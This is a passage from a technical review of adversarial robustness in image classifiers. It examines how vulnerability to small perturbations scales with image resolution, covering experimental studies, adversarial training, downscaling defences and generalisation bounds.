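Estimates of intrinsic dimension are lower still, because they allow the data to lie on a curved surface (a data manifold). With three estimators, Haldar and colleagues obtained 13 to 38 dimensions for MNIST and 9 to 32 for CIFAR-10. For ImageNet photographs of dogs and churches, one estimator gave 29 dimensions at 64×64 pixels and 31 at 320×320, although d was 25 times as large. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues similarly found that the fraction of the input space occupied by image classes shrinks exponentially as resolution rises.

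The proof of Melamed and colleagues needs data that leaves some directions of the input space empty, and a low intrinsic dimension doesn't guarantee that. A circle is one-dimensional, but its points extend in both directions of the plane, so training on them would change a neuron's weights in both. A curved manifold of 30 dimensions could likewise extend in every direction of the input space, so that training changes all the weights. Melamed and colleagues list curved manifolds as an open problem. *Adversarial Spheres* (2018) also showed, for artificial data, that some adversarial examples lie on the data manifold itself, and empty directions cannot explain those.

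Photographs also have some variance in nearly every direction. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, examined the CIFAR-10 truck photographs and found variances that fell below 10⁻⁶, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. A variance of 10⁻⁶ corresponds to a standard deviation of about a quarter of a grey level. Even variance this small causes gradient descent to change the corresponding weights.

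Training may be very slow to change the weights in directions where the data varies little. Haldar, Xing and colleagues (2024) studied such directions, rather than ones with no variance, in *Adversarial Vulnerability due to On-Manifold Inseparability*. In their example, wing length varies widely and separates most birds from insects, while the presence of a beak varies little but distinguishes the rest. For logistic regression and two-layer linear networks, they proved that the number of steps needed to learn the low-variance weights grows with (σ₁/σ₂)², where σ₁ and σ₂ are the standard deviations in the high- and low-variance directions. The loss can become small long before those weights are right. The attacks used in adversarial training increase the variance in the low-variance directions, which would explain why it learns a robust classifier faster.

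To test this, Haldar and colleagues trained networks on clean images for up to 4,000 passes through the data. Accuracy under PGD kept rising and reached about 60% on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8 grey levels, compared with 46% for the adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues. Networks with batch normalisation did not improve in this way. These results are weak evidence of robustness, because the training loss was close to zero after about ten passes and networks this confident may mask their gradients.

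### Whether attacks train every direction

The claim that perturbed images fill every direction is exactly true for enlarged images, because they don't vary at all in some directions and any perturbation there is large by comparison. For photographs, it depends on how an attack distributes its perturbation among directions. Suppose CIFAR-10 pixel values have a standard deviation of 0.2. The component figures then imply that photographs typically vary by about 1.1 along each of the first 98 components and about 0.05 along each of the last 2,856. The square of the ratio between these, which determines the number of training steps, is about 500. A perturbation of 8 grey levels per value has length 1.7. If attacks spread this evenly over all 3,072 directions, each direction would get about 0.03, and the squared ratio would fall only to about 360. An attack that put the whole perturbation into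 one low-variance direction would move the image further than photographs typically vary along the main components.

Real attacks are much closer to the concentrated kind. *Low Rank Adaptation for Adversarial Perturbation* (2026) reports that perturbations largely occupy a few dominant directions. *Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions* finds that seven of MNIST's 784 directions account for about two thirds of the adversarial effect, while removing seven random directions barely changes it.

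So a finite number of attack steps probably does not train all directions equally, but this may do little harm. In the two-layer network of Melamed and colleagues, all orthogonal gradients are combinations of the m untrained weight parts. The output therefore responds to at most m empty directions, regardless of how many there are, and a gradient-based attack finds the combination that matters most at each training image. Combinations that matter only at other images could remain untrained. Training on more images might reach them, but taking more attack steps on the same images would not necessarily do so.

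Khoury and Hadfield-Menell (2018), in *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples*, argued that the number of images is the main obstacle. A robust classifier has to be correct everywhere within a distance ε of the data manifold, but adversarial training only covers balls of radius ε around the training images. Their Theorem 5 shows that, for a fixed number of images, these balls cover a shrinking share of the region within ε of the manifold, and that this share tends to zero as the codimension (the number of empty directions) grows.

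To test this, they trained networks with PGD on 450 points from two parallel planes, one for each class, a distance of 2 apart. With 500 empty directions, the covered share is at most 0.7% by their formula. As they added empty directions, the adversarially trained networks became easier to fool, while a classifier that copies the label of the nearest training point stayed perfectly robust. Training on 1,682 and then 6,498 points made the networks more robust, but they still did not match the nearest-neighbour classifier. *Adversarial Training with Voronoi Constraints* (2019) makes the same argument against training inside balls.

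This is the clearest counterexample to the idea that adversarial training always removes the effect of empty directions. It is also an unusually hard test, because the training budget of 1 was exactly half the distance between the planes, so the balls of the two classes touched and left no room for error. The volume argument is weaker than it seems, because a network that ignores the empty directions is correct throughout the neighbourhood, however little of it the balls cover. Adversarial training may have succeeded on the enlarged CIFAR-10 photographs because there were far more training images and the budget was well below the distance between most classes.

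Large robust networks still respond to many directions in which photographs hardly vary. Salvatore and colleagues started from random noise, changed it until a network assigned it to a chosen class with 90% confidence, and measured how many dimensions the resulting images filled. The images filled about 3,060 of 3,072 dimensions for an ordinary CIFAR-10 network and about 250 for the most robust networks. Photographs of one class fill about ten by the same measure. Part of the difference between networks comes from the method, since less robust networks reach 90% confidence on images that are still almost pure noise, and noise fills every dimension. This probably explains less of the figure of 250, because the noise had to be changed a lot to produce those images.

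Nobody seems to have measured sensitivity in each direction before and after adversarial training while varying the number of attack steps. Enlarged images would suit this test because the directions in which the data doesn't vary are known exactly.

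## Experiments on real photographs at several resolutions

Researchers shrink large photographs to several sizes to vary the amount of real detail while keeping the scene the same. In most of these studies, networks for larger images are easier to fool. The largest study, from 2026, found that this was also true after adversarial training. However, its training attacks were probably weaker per pixel on larger images, so it does not show what adversarial training at a fixed budget per pixel would do.

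### Networks without adversarial training

Haldar and colleagues trained 18-layer networks to tell dogs from churches in ImageNet photographs of 64, 128 and 320 pixels per side, and averaged the results over 30 random seeds. Under ℓ∞ PGD attacks of up to 16 grey levels, the networks became more vulnerable as resolution rose. Differences in ordinary accuracy cannot explain this, because accuracy was about 99% at every size.

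Medical scans show the same trend. *Adversarial Medical Image with Hierarchical Feature Hiding* (2023) describes attacks on disease classifiers for three-dimensional scans of 30×270×270 values, or about 2.2 million. Halving each side of the scans reduced d by a factor of eight and made the classifiers markedly more robust. The attack budgets were at most a fifth of a grey level. The three-dimensional classifiers were also easier to fool than classifiers for two-dimensional medical images with 196,608 values, but the networks and images differed in that comparison, as well as the input size.

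Part of the effect comes from the number of values an attacker can change. *Adversarial vulnerability of powerful near out-of-distribution detection* (2022) isolates this factor by using the same network and pictures throughout. The network, which detects images unlike its training data, takes 384×384 inputs, so 32×32 photographs must be enlarged first. The network was harder to fool when the attacker could change only the 32×32 original than when the attacker could change the enlarged version, which has 144 times as many values.

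Factors other than image size also strongly affect robustness. According to *Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Based Medical Image Analysis Systems* (2019), attacks on medical images succeed with changes of about one grey level, while targeted attacks on ImageNet photographs of the same size often need more than eight.

Large attack budgets can also hide the effect of image size. Pan and Zufelt (2020), in *On Intrinsic Dataset Properties for Adversarial Machine Learning*, trained networks on ImageNet at 56, 112 and 224 pixels per side and attacked them with budgets of 2 to 16 grey levels. Accuracy fell to between 0% and 3.1% at every size, and they drew no conclusion about a trend.

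### Twelve ImageNet classes with PGD training

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues repeated their CIFAR-10 experiment on larger images that contained real detail. They merged similar ImageNet classes into 12 broad ones, which gave about 80,000 photographs of 256×256 pixels, and shrank these to several sizes. As before, they trained networks at each size against PGD attacks of increasing strength.

Vulnerability depended on the input dimension d in essentially the same way as it did for the enlarged CIFAR-10 photographs. PGD training, however, gave a much better trade-off between accuracy and vulnerability on the full-size photographs than on shrunken copies, which seems to conflict with the first result.

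The observations are compatible because they compare different pairs of networks. Dimension dependence compares networks trained at the same strength, while the trade-off compares networks that are equally vulnerable, whatever training strength that takes. Some invented numbers show how this works:

| Network | Training strength | Accuracy | Vulnerability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64×64 images | moderate | 75% | 10% |
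| 256×256 images | moderate | 88% | 16% |
| 256×256 images | strong | 82% | 10% |

After moderate adversarial training, the network for larger images is more vulnerable than the one for smaller images. But it starts with higher accuracy because its images contain more detail, and stronger training can trade some of that accuracy for robustness. The large-image network is then as robust as the small-image network and still more accurate.

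PGD training works better on full-size images than on images that are shrunk first. But on enlarged CIFAR-10 photographs, where the extra pixels added no detail, the trade-offs were the same at different sizes.

This experiment is weak evidence that sensitivity still grows with the input dimension d after strong adversarial training. If the dependence on d was essentially the same as for the enlarged photographs, it presumably weakened with stronger training here too. The test attack was probably also the same, at about 0.2 grey levels.

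### The 2026 study of 192 networks

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues ran the largest experiment of this kind. They used three collections of images, each shrunk to 64, 128, 256 and 400 pixels per side:

- VegSeed has 4,500 photographs of vegetable seeds in 15 classes.
- Food-30 has 15,000 photographs of dishes in 30 classes.
- ResynthDB has 17,411 AI-generated images, and the task is to identify which of ten image generators made each one.

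The experiments used four kinds of network at each image size. Three were convolutional networks pretrained on ImageNet: MobileNetV3-Small, ResNet-50 and EfficientNetV2-Small. The fourth combined a small trainable classifier with the frozen image encoder of CLIP, OpenAI's model trained on images paired with text. Each kind had four versions: one with ordinary training, one with adversarial training, one that first cleaned the image with JPEG compression, and one that first cleaned it with a denoising network. There were 64 trained networks per collection and 192 in total.

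To measure robustness, they ran PGD on each correctly classified test image until the label changed, allowing up to 5,000 steps and tuning the step size to keep the perturbation small. They recorded the mean squared error enough to fool the network on 90% of these images. The table gives the results for ResNet-50 on Food-30, with the square root of each error converted to grey levels.

| Image side | d | Ordinary training: squared error | Grey levels | Adversarial training: squared error | Grey levels |
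|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 12,288 | 1.35×10⁻⁵ | 0.94 | 3.16×10⁻⁴ | 4.5 |
| 128 | 49,152 | 4.86×10⁻⁶ | 0.56 | 1.49×10⁻⁴ | 3.1 |
| 256 | 196,608 | 2.08×10⁻⁶ | 0.37 | 8.65×10⁻⁵ | 2.4 |
| 400 | 480,000 | 1.72×10⁻⁶ | 0.33 | 5.68×10⁻⁵ | 1.9 |

Adversarial training made this network much more robust at every size. Even at 400 pixels, the adversarially trained network tolerated about twice as large a change per pixel as the ordinary one did at 64. But its tolerance, measured in squared error, still fell by a factor of 5.6 as the images grew, compared with 7.8 after ordinary training.

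Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues plotted the attack's success rate against the distortion for the most robust network at each size. The whole curve moved towards smaller distortions as resolution rose, so the trend does not depend on the 90% threshold.

Targeted attacks, which aim for a particular wrong label, also became easier as image size increased. On Food-30, where the adversarially trained ResNet-50 was the most robust network at every size, the squared error needed for a targeted attack, averaged over target classes, fell from 1.12×10⁻³ to 1.49×10⁻⁴. A targeted attack needed 3.6 times the squared error of an untargeted one at 64 pixels and 2.6 times at 400 pixels.

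### How fast robustness falls

The theorems about untrained networks suggest a rate to compare these figures with, in which the squared error per pixel falls as 1/d. To first order, the ℓ2 distance to the nearest class boundary is the gap between the correct class's score and its closest rival's, divided by the ℓ2 norm of that gap's gradient. In the untrained networks covered by Theorem 5 of Simon-Gabriel and colleagues, the ℓ2 norm of each score's gradient does not depend on d. If the gap does not depend on d either, the distance to the boundary is a constant r, and the squared error per pixel is r²/d.

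When images grow from 64 to 400 pixels per side, d grows 39-fold, so the squared error should fall 39-fold. The tolerated change per pixel should therefore fall 6.25-fold, which is the familiar √d growth in sensitivity.

For ResNet-50 on Food-30, the tolerated change per pixel fell much more slowly than d^(−0.5), roughly as d^(−0.28) after ordinary training and d^(−0.23) after adversarial training. The ℓ2 distance to the boundary, which would stay constant under d^(−0.5), therefore grew from 0.41 to 0.91 after ordinary training and from 2.0 to 5.2 after adversarial training.

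Larger images may give the correct class a larger lead, because more detail supports it. Average pooling is another possible cause. ResNet-50 halves the image's width and height five times and then averages over the remaining positions, 4 for a 64-pixel image and 169 for a 400-pixel one. Averaging over more positions shrinks the gradient. If Theorem 11 applied exactly, the ℓ2 norm would fall by a factor of 6.5, enough to cancel the growth in sensitivity. The theorem does not cover trained weights or residual networks such as ResNet-50, but it shows that 39-fold is not the only rate one could expect. The observed rates lie between the two predictions.

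The results for the other networks are much less consistent. The table shows how many times smaller the squared error was at 400 pixels than at 64.

| Network | VegSeed, ordinary | VegSeed, adversarial | Food-30, ordinary | Food-30, adversarial | ResynthDB, ordinary | ResynthDB, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNet | 7.0 | 5.0 | 28 | 14 | 92 | 342 |
| ResNet-50 | 2.5 | 5.6 | 7.8 | 5.6 | 132 | 235 |
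| EfficientNet | 9.9 | 30 | 13.6 | 13.5 | 8.4 | 23 |
| CLIP | 10 | 5.7 | 6.5 | 4.9 | 26 | 26 |

Adversarial training increased robustness at every image size, on every collection and for every kind of network. The distortion needed to fool a network, measured as change per pixel, rose between 1.3-fold and 7.9-fold.

Adversarial training had no consistent effect on the rate of decline. On Food-30, the fall was smaller after adversarial training for three kinds of network and the same for EfficientNet. On ResynthDB, it was larger for three kinds and the same for CLIP, and on VegSeed the results were split evenly. The geometric mean of the fall over all 12 pairs was 15-fold after ordinary training and 18-fold after adversarial training, but the individual results vary so widely that this difference means little.

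ResynthDB is the only collection where the fall exceeded 39-fold. There the ℓ2 distance to the boundary shrank as the images grew, so the number of pixels cannot fully explain the fall under the constant-norm argument. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues suggest that the effect may be stronger where classification relies on weaker cues. The traces left by an image generator are probably faint and fine-grained. Shrinking the images would remove many of these traces, so networks working on small images would have to use coarser features, which take a larger perturbation to disguise. At 400 pixels, the adversarially trained ResNet-50 could be fooled with typical changes of only 0.12 grey levels.

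The comparison on ResynthDB also depends heavily on the largest size. Up to 256 pixels, the squared error for MobileNet fell 14-fold after adversarial training and 93-fold after ordinary training, so adversarial training seemed to slow the decline. Between 256 and 400 pixels, the error fell another 24-fold for the adversarially trained network but stayed the same for the ordinary one. An unsuccessful training run at 400 pixels could produce this pattern, but it is impossible to tell with only one network per combination.

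Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues summarise the decline as roughly sixfold on Food-30 and more than 20-fold on ResynthDB. These figures use the most robust network at each image size. On ResynthDB that was an adversarially trained MobileNet at 64 pixels but CLIP with JPEG compression at 400, so the figures understate the decline of individual networks, which was much steeper. The same method gives a 15-fold decline on VegSeed.

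### Was the adversarial training equally strong at every size?

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues started from the ordinarily trained networks and continued training them on a mixture of clean and attacked images. Each training attack stopped as soon as the predicted label changed, so the network learned from perturbations only just large enough to fool it. To test whether adversarial training removes dimension dependence, one would instead train at every image size with the same perturbation budget per pixel.

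The strength of this training depends on the network's current robustness. At the start of training on Food-30, fooling ResNet-50 on 90% of the images took perturbations of up to 0.94 grey levels at 64 pixels but only up to 0.33 at 400 pixels. The training attacks on the larger images were therefore weaker per pixel from the start. They could grow as the network became more robust, but they did not have to reach the size of the attacks on the smaller images.

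The nominal ℓ2 budget of 1,000 did not equalise them either. It is larger than the distance between an all-black and an all-white image of 400×400 pixels, which is 693, so it never limited the attack. The limit may instead have been the number of steps, which was at most 200 in the training attack, with a step size of 0.01. If each step had an ℓ2 length of 0.01, as is usual for this kind of PGD, the attack could move an image by at most 2. That is 4.6 grey levels per value at 64×64 pixels but only 0.74 at 400×400.

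Weaker training on larger images would leave networks more vulnerable at those sizes even if adversarial training at a fixed budget removed the growth with d. The experiment therefore shows that this version of adversarial training does not remove the growth, but it cannot show that the standard version of Mądry and colleagues, which uses a fixed ℓ∞ budget, would also fail. On enlarged CIFAR-10 photographs, where the training budget per pixel was the same at every size, strong enough training did remove the growth.

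Several other features of the experiment make the exact rates uncertain:

- The test sets were small, with 450 images for VegSeed, 1,500 for Food-30 and about 1,740 for ResynthDB. The 90% threshold on VegSeed depends on the 45 or so images that are hardest to attack.
- The convolutional networks had learned from ImageNet before training on these collections. The filters they started with may suit some image sizes better than others.
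- Networks for larger images usually had higher clean accuracy, and the attacks covered only correctly classified images. The larger sizes may therefore include more difficult images, on which the correct class has a smaller lead. This would exaggerate the decline.
- PGD was the only attack. If it comes less close to the smallest possible perturbation on larger images, the true decline is steeper than the measured one.

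The CLIP results are the hardest to interpret, because CLIP's encoder takes 224×224 images and every picture was resized to fit. If the attack changed the picture after resizing, the attacker could change 150,528 values at every nominal size, and the decline must come from the detail in the pictures. If it changed the picture before resizing, the attacker could change more values at larger sizes, as in the experiment with enlarged 32×32 photographs, but the encoder still received the same number of pixels. Either way, the results don't show how a network designed for larger inputs would behave.

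Even with these limits, the decline appeared in all 12 pairs of ordinary and adversarially trained networks, and measurement problems alone seem unlikely to produce it so consistently. The cause is less clear. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues argue that the shrinking share of the input space that image classes occupy undermines the usual geometric proofs that adversarial examples are inevitable. They leave open whether the decline comes from geometry combined with the image distribution or from the networks' design.

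### Shrinking images as a defence

If smaller images are harder to attack, one defence is to shrink every image before classifying it. How well this works depends on whether the attacker accounts for the shrinking. *On Inherent Adversarial Robustness of Active Vision Systems* (2024) considers attacks computed on 224×224 images that are then shrunk to 96 or 128 pixels per side, and suggests that shrinking the image also weakens the perturbation.

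*With Friends Like These, Who Needs Adversaries?* (2018) shows how an attacker can recover from a defence that shrinks each image and then enlarges it to its original size. The experiment used AlexNet, an early ImageNet network with 227×227 inputs, and the DeepFool attack, which repeatedly steps towards the nearest estimated class boundary. DeepFool computed its perturbations without accounting for the defence, but they could then be multiplied by a constant.

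| Side after shrinking | Clean accuracy | Fooled by original perturbation | By one 5 times as large | By one 10 times as large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 227 (no shrinking) | 57.75% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 200 | 55.80% | 32.75% | 94.35% | 97.65% |
| 150 | 53.50% | 35.55% | 89.25% | 95.65% |
| 100 | 48.10% | 41.65% | 74.80% | 88.30% |

Shrinking the images to 100 pixels reduced accuracy by nearly ten percentage points and stopped more than half of the original attacks. Making the perturbations ten times as large restored most of the attack's success, although their average ℓ2 length was still only 1.5% of the image's. An attacker who knew about the defence could instead restrict DeepFool to patterns that survive shrinking, which made it as effective as on the unprotected network without enlarging the perturbations.

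This defence did not retrain the network, which still responded just as strongly to the patterns that survived. If a network is instead trained on small images, and larger images are shrunk by averaging blocks of pixels, the shrinking and the network together are at least as robust under an ℓ∞ budget as the network alone is on small images. Adversarial training can make the network robust at that smaller size.

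Smaller images lose detail, which is a drawback for chest X-rays, for example, where signs of disease can be subtle. *Higher Chest X-ray Resolution Improves Classification Performance* (2023) compared sizes from 64×64 to 1024×1024 pixels without any attacks. The largest size gave the best results on average and for 11 of 14 classes.

Losing too much detail can also reduce accuracy under attack. Pan and Zufelt trained undefended networks on CIFAR-100, a collection of 32×32 photographs in 100 classes. Networks trained at the original size were more accurate under every attack than those trained at 16×16 or 64×64. Similar classes became too hard to tell apart at 16×16, while enlarging the photographs to 64×64 added no detail but gave the attacker more pixels to change.

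With adversarial training, it seems better to keep the detail in images than to shrink them. In the 12-class ImageNet experiment, PGD training at full size achieved higher accuracy at the same vulnerability than PGD training on shrunken images. Enlarging images at test time can also help. *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet* (2023) reports that adversarially trained networks were most robust to ℓ∞ attacks at 256 or 288 pixels per side, above their training size. The gain against ℓ2 attacks was marginal when the budget per pixel stayed constant.

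## Why small gradients on training images may not carry over to new images

Adversarial training lowers the loss gradient only at the training images and their attacked versions. If these small gradients do not carry over to new images, a network can meet its training objective at every image size and still be more sensitive to perturbations of new images when the images are larger. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues measured such a gap between training images and new ones in their networks for enlarged CIFAR-10 photographs.

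### Gradients on training images and on test images

After ordinary training, the √d growth in gradient norms appeared only on test images. From about the 50th pass through the data, the average ℓ1 norm rose on the test images, while on the training images it kept falling until it no longer depended on image size. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues suggest that networks tend to return to the large gradients they had before training when they are evaluated away from the training images, unless regularisation is very strong.

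Confidence can produce a similar pattern even if the scores are equally sensitive on all images, because confident predictions shrink the loss gradient. Suppose the weights of a logistic classifier grow as √d, with an ℓ1 norm of 100 for 32×32 images and 800 for 256×256 images. If the margin on a typical training image is 8 at the smaller size and 10.1 at the larger one, both loss gradients have a norm of about 0.03. On a misclassified test image with a margin of −1, the norms are 73 and 585. The scores' sensitivity grows as √d on both training and test images because the weights are the same, but this growth appears in the loss gradient only where the classifier is unsure or wrong.

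The training images in the experiment were probably also harder to fool, because PGD raised the loss much less on them than on test images. But PGD relies on the gradient of the loss and can fail where the loss is almost flat, so gradient masking could explain part of that difference. Comparing the gradients of the class scores instead of the loss would show whether the network is less sensitive at its training images or only more confident about them.

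### Early stopping and robust overfitting

The gap between training and test gradients widened during training, and Simon-Gabriel and colleagues describe early stopping as a defence. Since the gap also grew with √d, early stopping should help most on the largest images, but they reported its effect only at 256 pixels per side.

Networks trained against stronger attacks have a related problem called robust overfitting. During training, the error under attack on test images first falls and then rises again, while the error under attack on training images keeps falling. Tsilivis and colleagues describe this as typical of adversarial training and credit Rice and colleagues, who studied it in 2020. It differs from the enlarged-photograph experiment, where vulnerability rose under weak or no adversarial training while the ordinary test error kept falling.

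The robust generalisation gap, the difference between robustness on training images and on new ones, is already large for small images. *Rademacher Complexity for Adversarially Robust Generalization* (Yin, Ramchandran and Bartlett, 2018) gives the example of a network trained on CIFAR-10 with the PGD method of Mądry and colleagues. Under attack, the network classified about 96% of the training images correctly but only 47% of the test images. Generalisation could therefore have a large effect on robustness to new images, but this example does not show that the gap grows with d.

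### A case where robustness needs more examples

One reason to expect growth is a theorem that Schmidt and colleagues proved in 2018. As Yin and colleagues summarise it, the theorem concerns telling apart two classes whose images are normally distributed around different centres. A constant number of training examples is enough for ordinary accuracy at any dimension d, but robust accuracy requires a number that grows as √d.

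A simple version of the task shows how this can happen. Suppose each of the d pixel values in an image averages +1 in one class and −1 in the other, plus independent noise with standard deviation σ = ½d^(1/4). σ is then 3.7 for a 32×32 colour image and 9.8 for a 224×224 one. A learner sees a single labelled image from the +1 class and uses it as the weight vector.

On new images, this classifier's average score is about four standard deviations from zero at both sizes, so it is almost always right. An ℓ∞ attack of size ε lowers the score by ε times the ℓ1 norm of the weights, and most of that norm comes from noise in the single training example. The average absolute weight is 3.1 at the smaller size and 7.9 at the larger one, while the useful part of the score is 1 per pixel. An attack therefore cancels the average score at ε = 0.33 for the small image and at ε = 0.13 for the large one. A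 classifier built from the true averages would have equal weights and could withstand an ε of nearly 1 at either size.

Averaging n examples divides the noise in the weights by √n. Since σ² grows as √d, the learner needs seven examples at the larger size to match the tolerance it gets from one at the smaller size.

The result depends on how the noise changes with image size. If σ stayed at 3.7, the tolerance would stay at about 0.33 however many pixels the image had. More dimensions make robust learning harder in this example only because each pixel becomes a weaker clue to the class. The theorem doesn't establish whether higher resolution weakens each pixel in this way in photographs, which would have to be tested empirically.

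### A bound that grows with √d

A second argument uses Rademacher complexity, a measure of how well a family of classifiers can fit random labels. Toss a coin for each of the n training images to give it a sign sᵢ of +1 or −1, and find the classifier f in the family whose scores best match these signs. The complexity is the average match over all possible coin tosses:

R = (1/n) · E[ max_f Σ sᵢ f(xᵢ) ]

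If a family can match random signs well, it can also memorise its training labels, and good results on the training images are then weak evidence about new ones. The adversarial version, R_adv, uses each image's score after the attack that hurts the correct label most. With high probability, every classifier in the family satisfies

robust error on new images ≤ robust training loss at margin ρ + (2/ρ)·R_adv + a term of order 1/√n

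The training loss here is zero for an image only if its score still favours the correct class by at least ρ after the attack.

Yin and colleagues worked out R_adv for linear classifiers under ℓ∞ attacks. Awasthi, Frank and Mohri (2020), in *Adversarial Learning Guarantees for Linear Hypotheses and Neural Networks*, extended the result to every ℓp attack and proved

R_adv ≤ R + (εW / 2√n) · max(d^(1/q − 1/r), 1)

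The symbols in the extra term are:

- ε is the attack budget in the ℓp norm, and ℓq is the dual norm, so 1/p + 1/q = 1.
- W is the largest ℓr norm that the weight vector may have.
- n is the number of training images, and d is the input dimension.

They also proved that R_adv is at least as large as both R and the extra term divided by √2. The extra term is therefore a property of the family of classifiers, not a weakness of the proof.

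The term arises because an attack lowers the correct class's score by ε‖w‖_q, the same amount for every image. Random signs rarely balance exactly, and among n of them the surplus of one sign over the other is typically about √n. Because of this surplus, a family that contains weights with a large ‖w‖_q can match the random signs better. Among weight vectors with ℓ2 norm W, the largest possible ℓ1 norm is W√d, reached when all the weights have the same magnitude.

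The table applies the formula to two attacks. Its last column assumes a fixed change per pixel, so an ℓ2 budget grows as √d.

| Attack | Norm that limits the weights | Factor max(d^(1/q − 1/r), 1) | Growth of the extra term at a fixed change per pixel |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | ℓ1 | 1 | none |
| ℓ∞ | ℓ2 | √d | √d |
| ℓ2 | ℓ1 | 1 | √d |
| ℓ2 | ℓ2 | 1 | √d |

Limiting the ℓ1 norm removes the growth under ℓ∞ attacks. It does not help against ℓ2 attacks with a growing budget, because the attacker can put the whole perturbation on one pixel with a large weight.

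Going from a 32×32 colour image to a 224×224 one raises the input dimension d from 3,072 to 150,528, and √d from 55 to 388. For ℓ∞ attacks on classifiers with a fixed ℓ2 limit, this makes the extra term seven times as large. The term shrinks only as 1/√n, where n is the number of training images, so offsetting the increase takes 49 times as many images. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, so the larger size would need 2.45 million to keep the term the same.

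### Why the bound may not apply to larger images

This calculation keeps W the same at both sizes. Tsilivis and colleagues point out that W may depend on the norm and on d, and enlarged images are an example. When each pixel becomes a block of four copies, a linear classifier can give each copy a quarter of the original weight and produce the same scores. This leaves the ℓ1 norm of its weights unchanged but halves the ℓ2 norm. W therefore falls as 1/√d, which cancels the √d in the bound. This fits the experiment on enlarged CIFAR-10 photographs, where strong adversarial training removed the growth on test images although there were no more photographs at 256 pixels than at 32.

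The bound also does not easily explain why robustness generalises so much worse than ordinary accuracy. If the weights have an ℓ2 norm of at most W, the ordinary complexity R is roughly W times the typical ℓ2 norm of an image, divided by √n. For photographs with the same average brightness and contrast, the image norm grows as √d, so R grows at the same rate as the extra term. If pixel values have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.2, an attack of 8 grey levels makes the extra term only about 8% of R at any image size. The attack could still have a large indirect effect if classifying attacked images with a comfortable margin requires much larger weights.

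Yin and colleagues used MNIST digits to test the effect of dimension. They trained linear classifiers on 1,000 random training digits under the worst ℓ∞ perturbations, which have an exact formula when the classifier is linear. They compared the original digits (d = 784) with shrunken (d = 196) and enlarged (d = 3,136) versions. The gap between training and test error under attack grew with d.

However, they also changed the pixel values to keep the ℓ2 length of each image constant. In the enlarged digits, a pixel of value *a* became four pixels of value *a*/2, while the attack budget stayed the same, so the attack was twice as strong relative to the pixel values. The best linear classifier for the enlarged digits under a budget of ε is equivalent to the best one for the original digits under a budget of 2ε. The growth in the gap between those two sizes can therefore be read as the effect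 of a stronger attack. The experiment confirms the theorem under its own conditions, but it doesn't show that the gap grows with image size when the relative change per pixel stays fixed.

Yin and colleagues proved a lower bound on R_adv that contains ε√(d/n) for the family of all ReLU networks whose layers together can lengthen a vector by at most a fixed factor. The bound describes the whole family, so a particular trained network may generalise much better than the worst member. They also trained a four-layer network on all of MNIST with PGD and found that an ℓ1 penalty on the weights reduced the gap. This fits the theory, although the network was not linear and they did not vary the image size in this test.

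Other measures of complexity lead to different conclusions. Yin and colleagues mention a proof by Cullina and colleagues that attacks do not increase the VC dimension of linear classifiers. This measure depends on the number of weights and ignores their size. A bound based on VC dimension would give no reason to expect robust accuracy to generalise worse than ordinary accuracy.

### Gradient descent prefers the wrong norm

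Training can limit the weights even without an explicit constraint. When many classifiers fit the training data equally well, the training algorithm determines which one it finds, an effect known as implicit bias. Ordinary gradient descent on a linear classifier favours weights with a small ℓ2 norm, whereas resisting ℓ∞ attacks requires a small ℓ1 norm. Tsilivis and colleagues argue that this mismatch makes robustness generalise poorly.

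Suppose one class contains an image with one strong pixel of value 1 and 100 weak pixels of value 0.1, and the other class contains its negative. The weights with the smallest ℓ2 norm that give the image a score of 1 are 0.5 for the strong pixel and 0.05 for each weak one. Their ℓ1 norm is 5.5, so an ℓ∞ attack of 0.18 reduces the score to zero. A single weight of 1 on the strong pixel gives the same score but has an ℓ1 norm of 1, so it withstands attacks of up to 1. If the image instead has 400 weak pixels of value 0.05, the solution with the smallest ℓ2 norm withstands only 0.095, while the single weight still withstands 1.

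Adversarial training corrects this only in part. Tsilivis and colleagues proved that gradient descent on attacked data approaches the weights with the smallest ℓ2 norm that still classify every attacked training example correctly. Their Theorem 4.3 assumes an exponential loss, infinitely small steps, unlimited training time and data that a linear classifier can separate under attack. An equivalent description is that the algorithm minimises

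‖w‖₂ + λ‖w‖₁

among weights that classify the clean examples correctly, where λ grows with the training budget. In the example with 100 weak pixels, training with a budget of 0.05 raises the tolerance only from 0.18 to 0.24. With a budget of 0.1 the weak pixels become useless, the algorithm drops them, and the tolerance jumps to 1. At the largest budget that still allows perfect training accuracy, all the algorithms they consider reach the same solution, so the mismatch no longer matters.

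How much it matters at smaller budgets depends on the data. Tsilivis and colleagues compared error bounds for classifiers with limited ℓ1 and ℓ2 norms under ℓ∞ attacks. In the table, "sparse" means only k of the d entries are non-zero. Non-zero entries have a size of about 1, and the table omits a factor of 1/√n from every bound.

| True weights | Images | Limited ℓ1 norm | Limited ℓ2 norm |
|---|---|---|---|
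| dense | dense | d√(log d) + εd | d + εd |
| sparse | dense | k√(log d) + εk | √(kd) + ε√(kd) |
| dense | sparse | d√(log d) + εd | √(kd) + εd |
| sparse | sparse | k√(log d) + εk | k + ε√(kd) |

The effect of requiring robustness is clearest when both the true weights and the images are sparse. Without attacks, the two bounds are nearly equal, but attacks add a term that grows as √d only for the ℓ2 limit. When the true weights are dense and the images sparse, the ℓ2 limit is the better choice even under attack.

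The ℓ2 bound gets steadily worse relative to the ℓ1 bound only if k stays fixed while d grows. This happens when the extra pixels are irrelevant, such as a grey border around a digit. In a higher-resolution photograph, the object covers more pixels, so k probably grows with d and the ratio between the two bounds hardly changes. Implicit bias therefore explains the harm done by useless pixels better than it explains the effect of finer detail.

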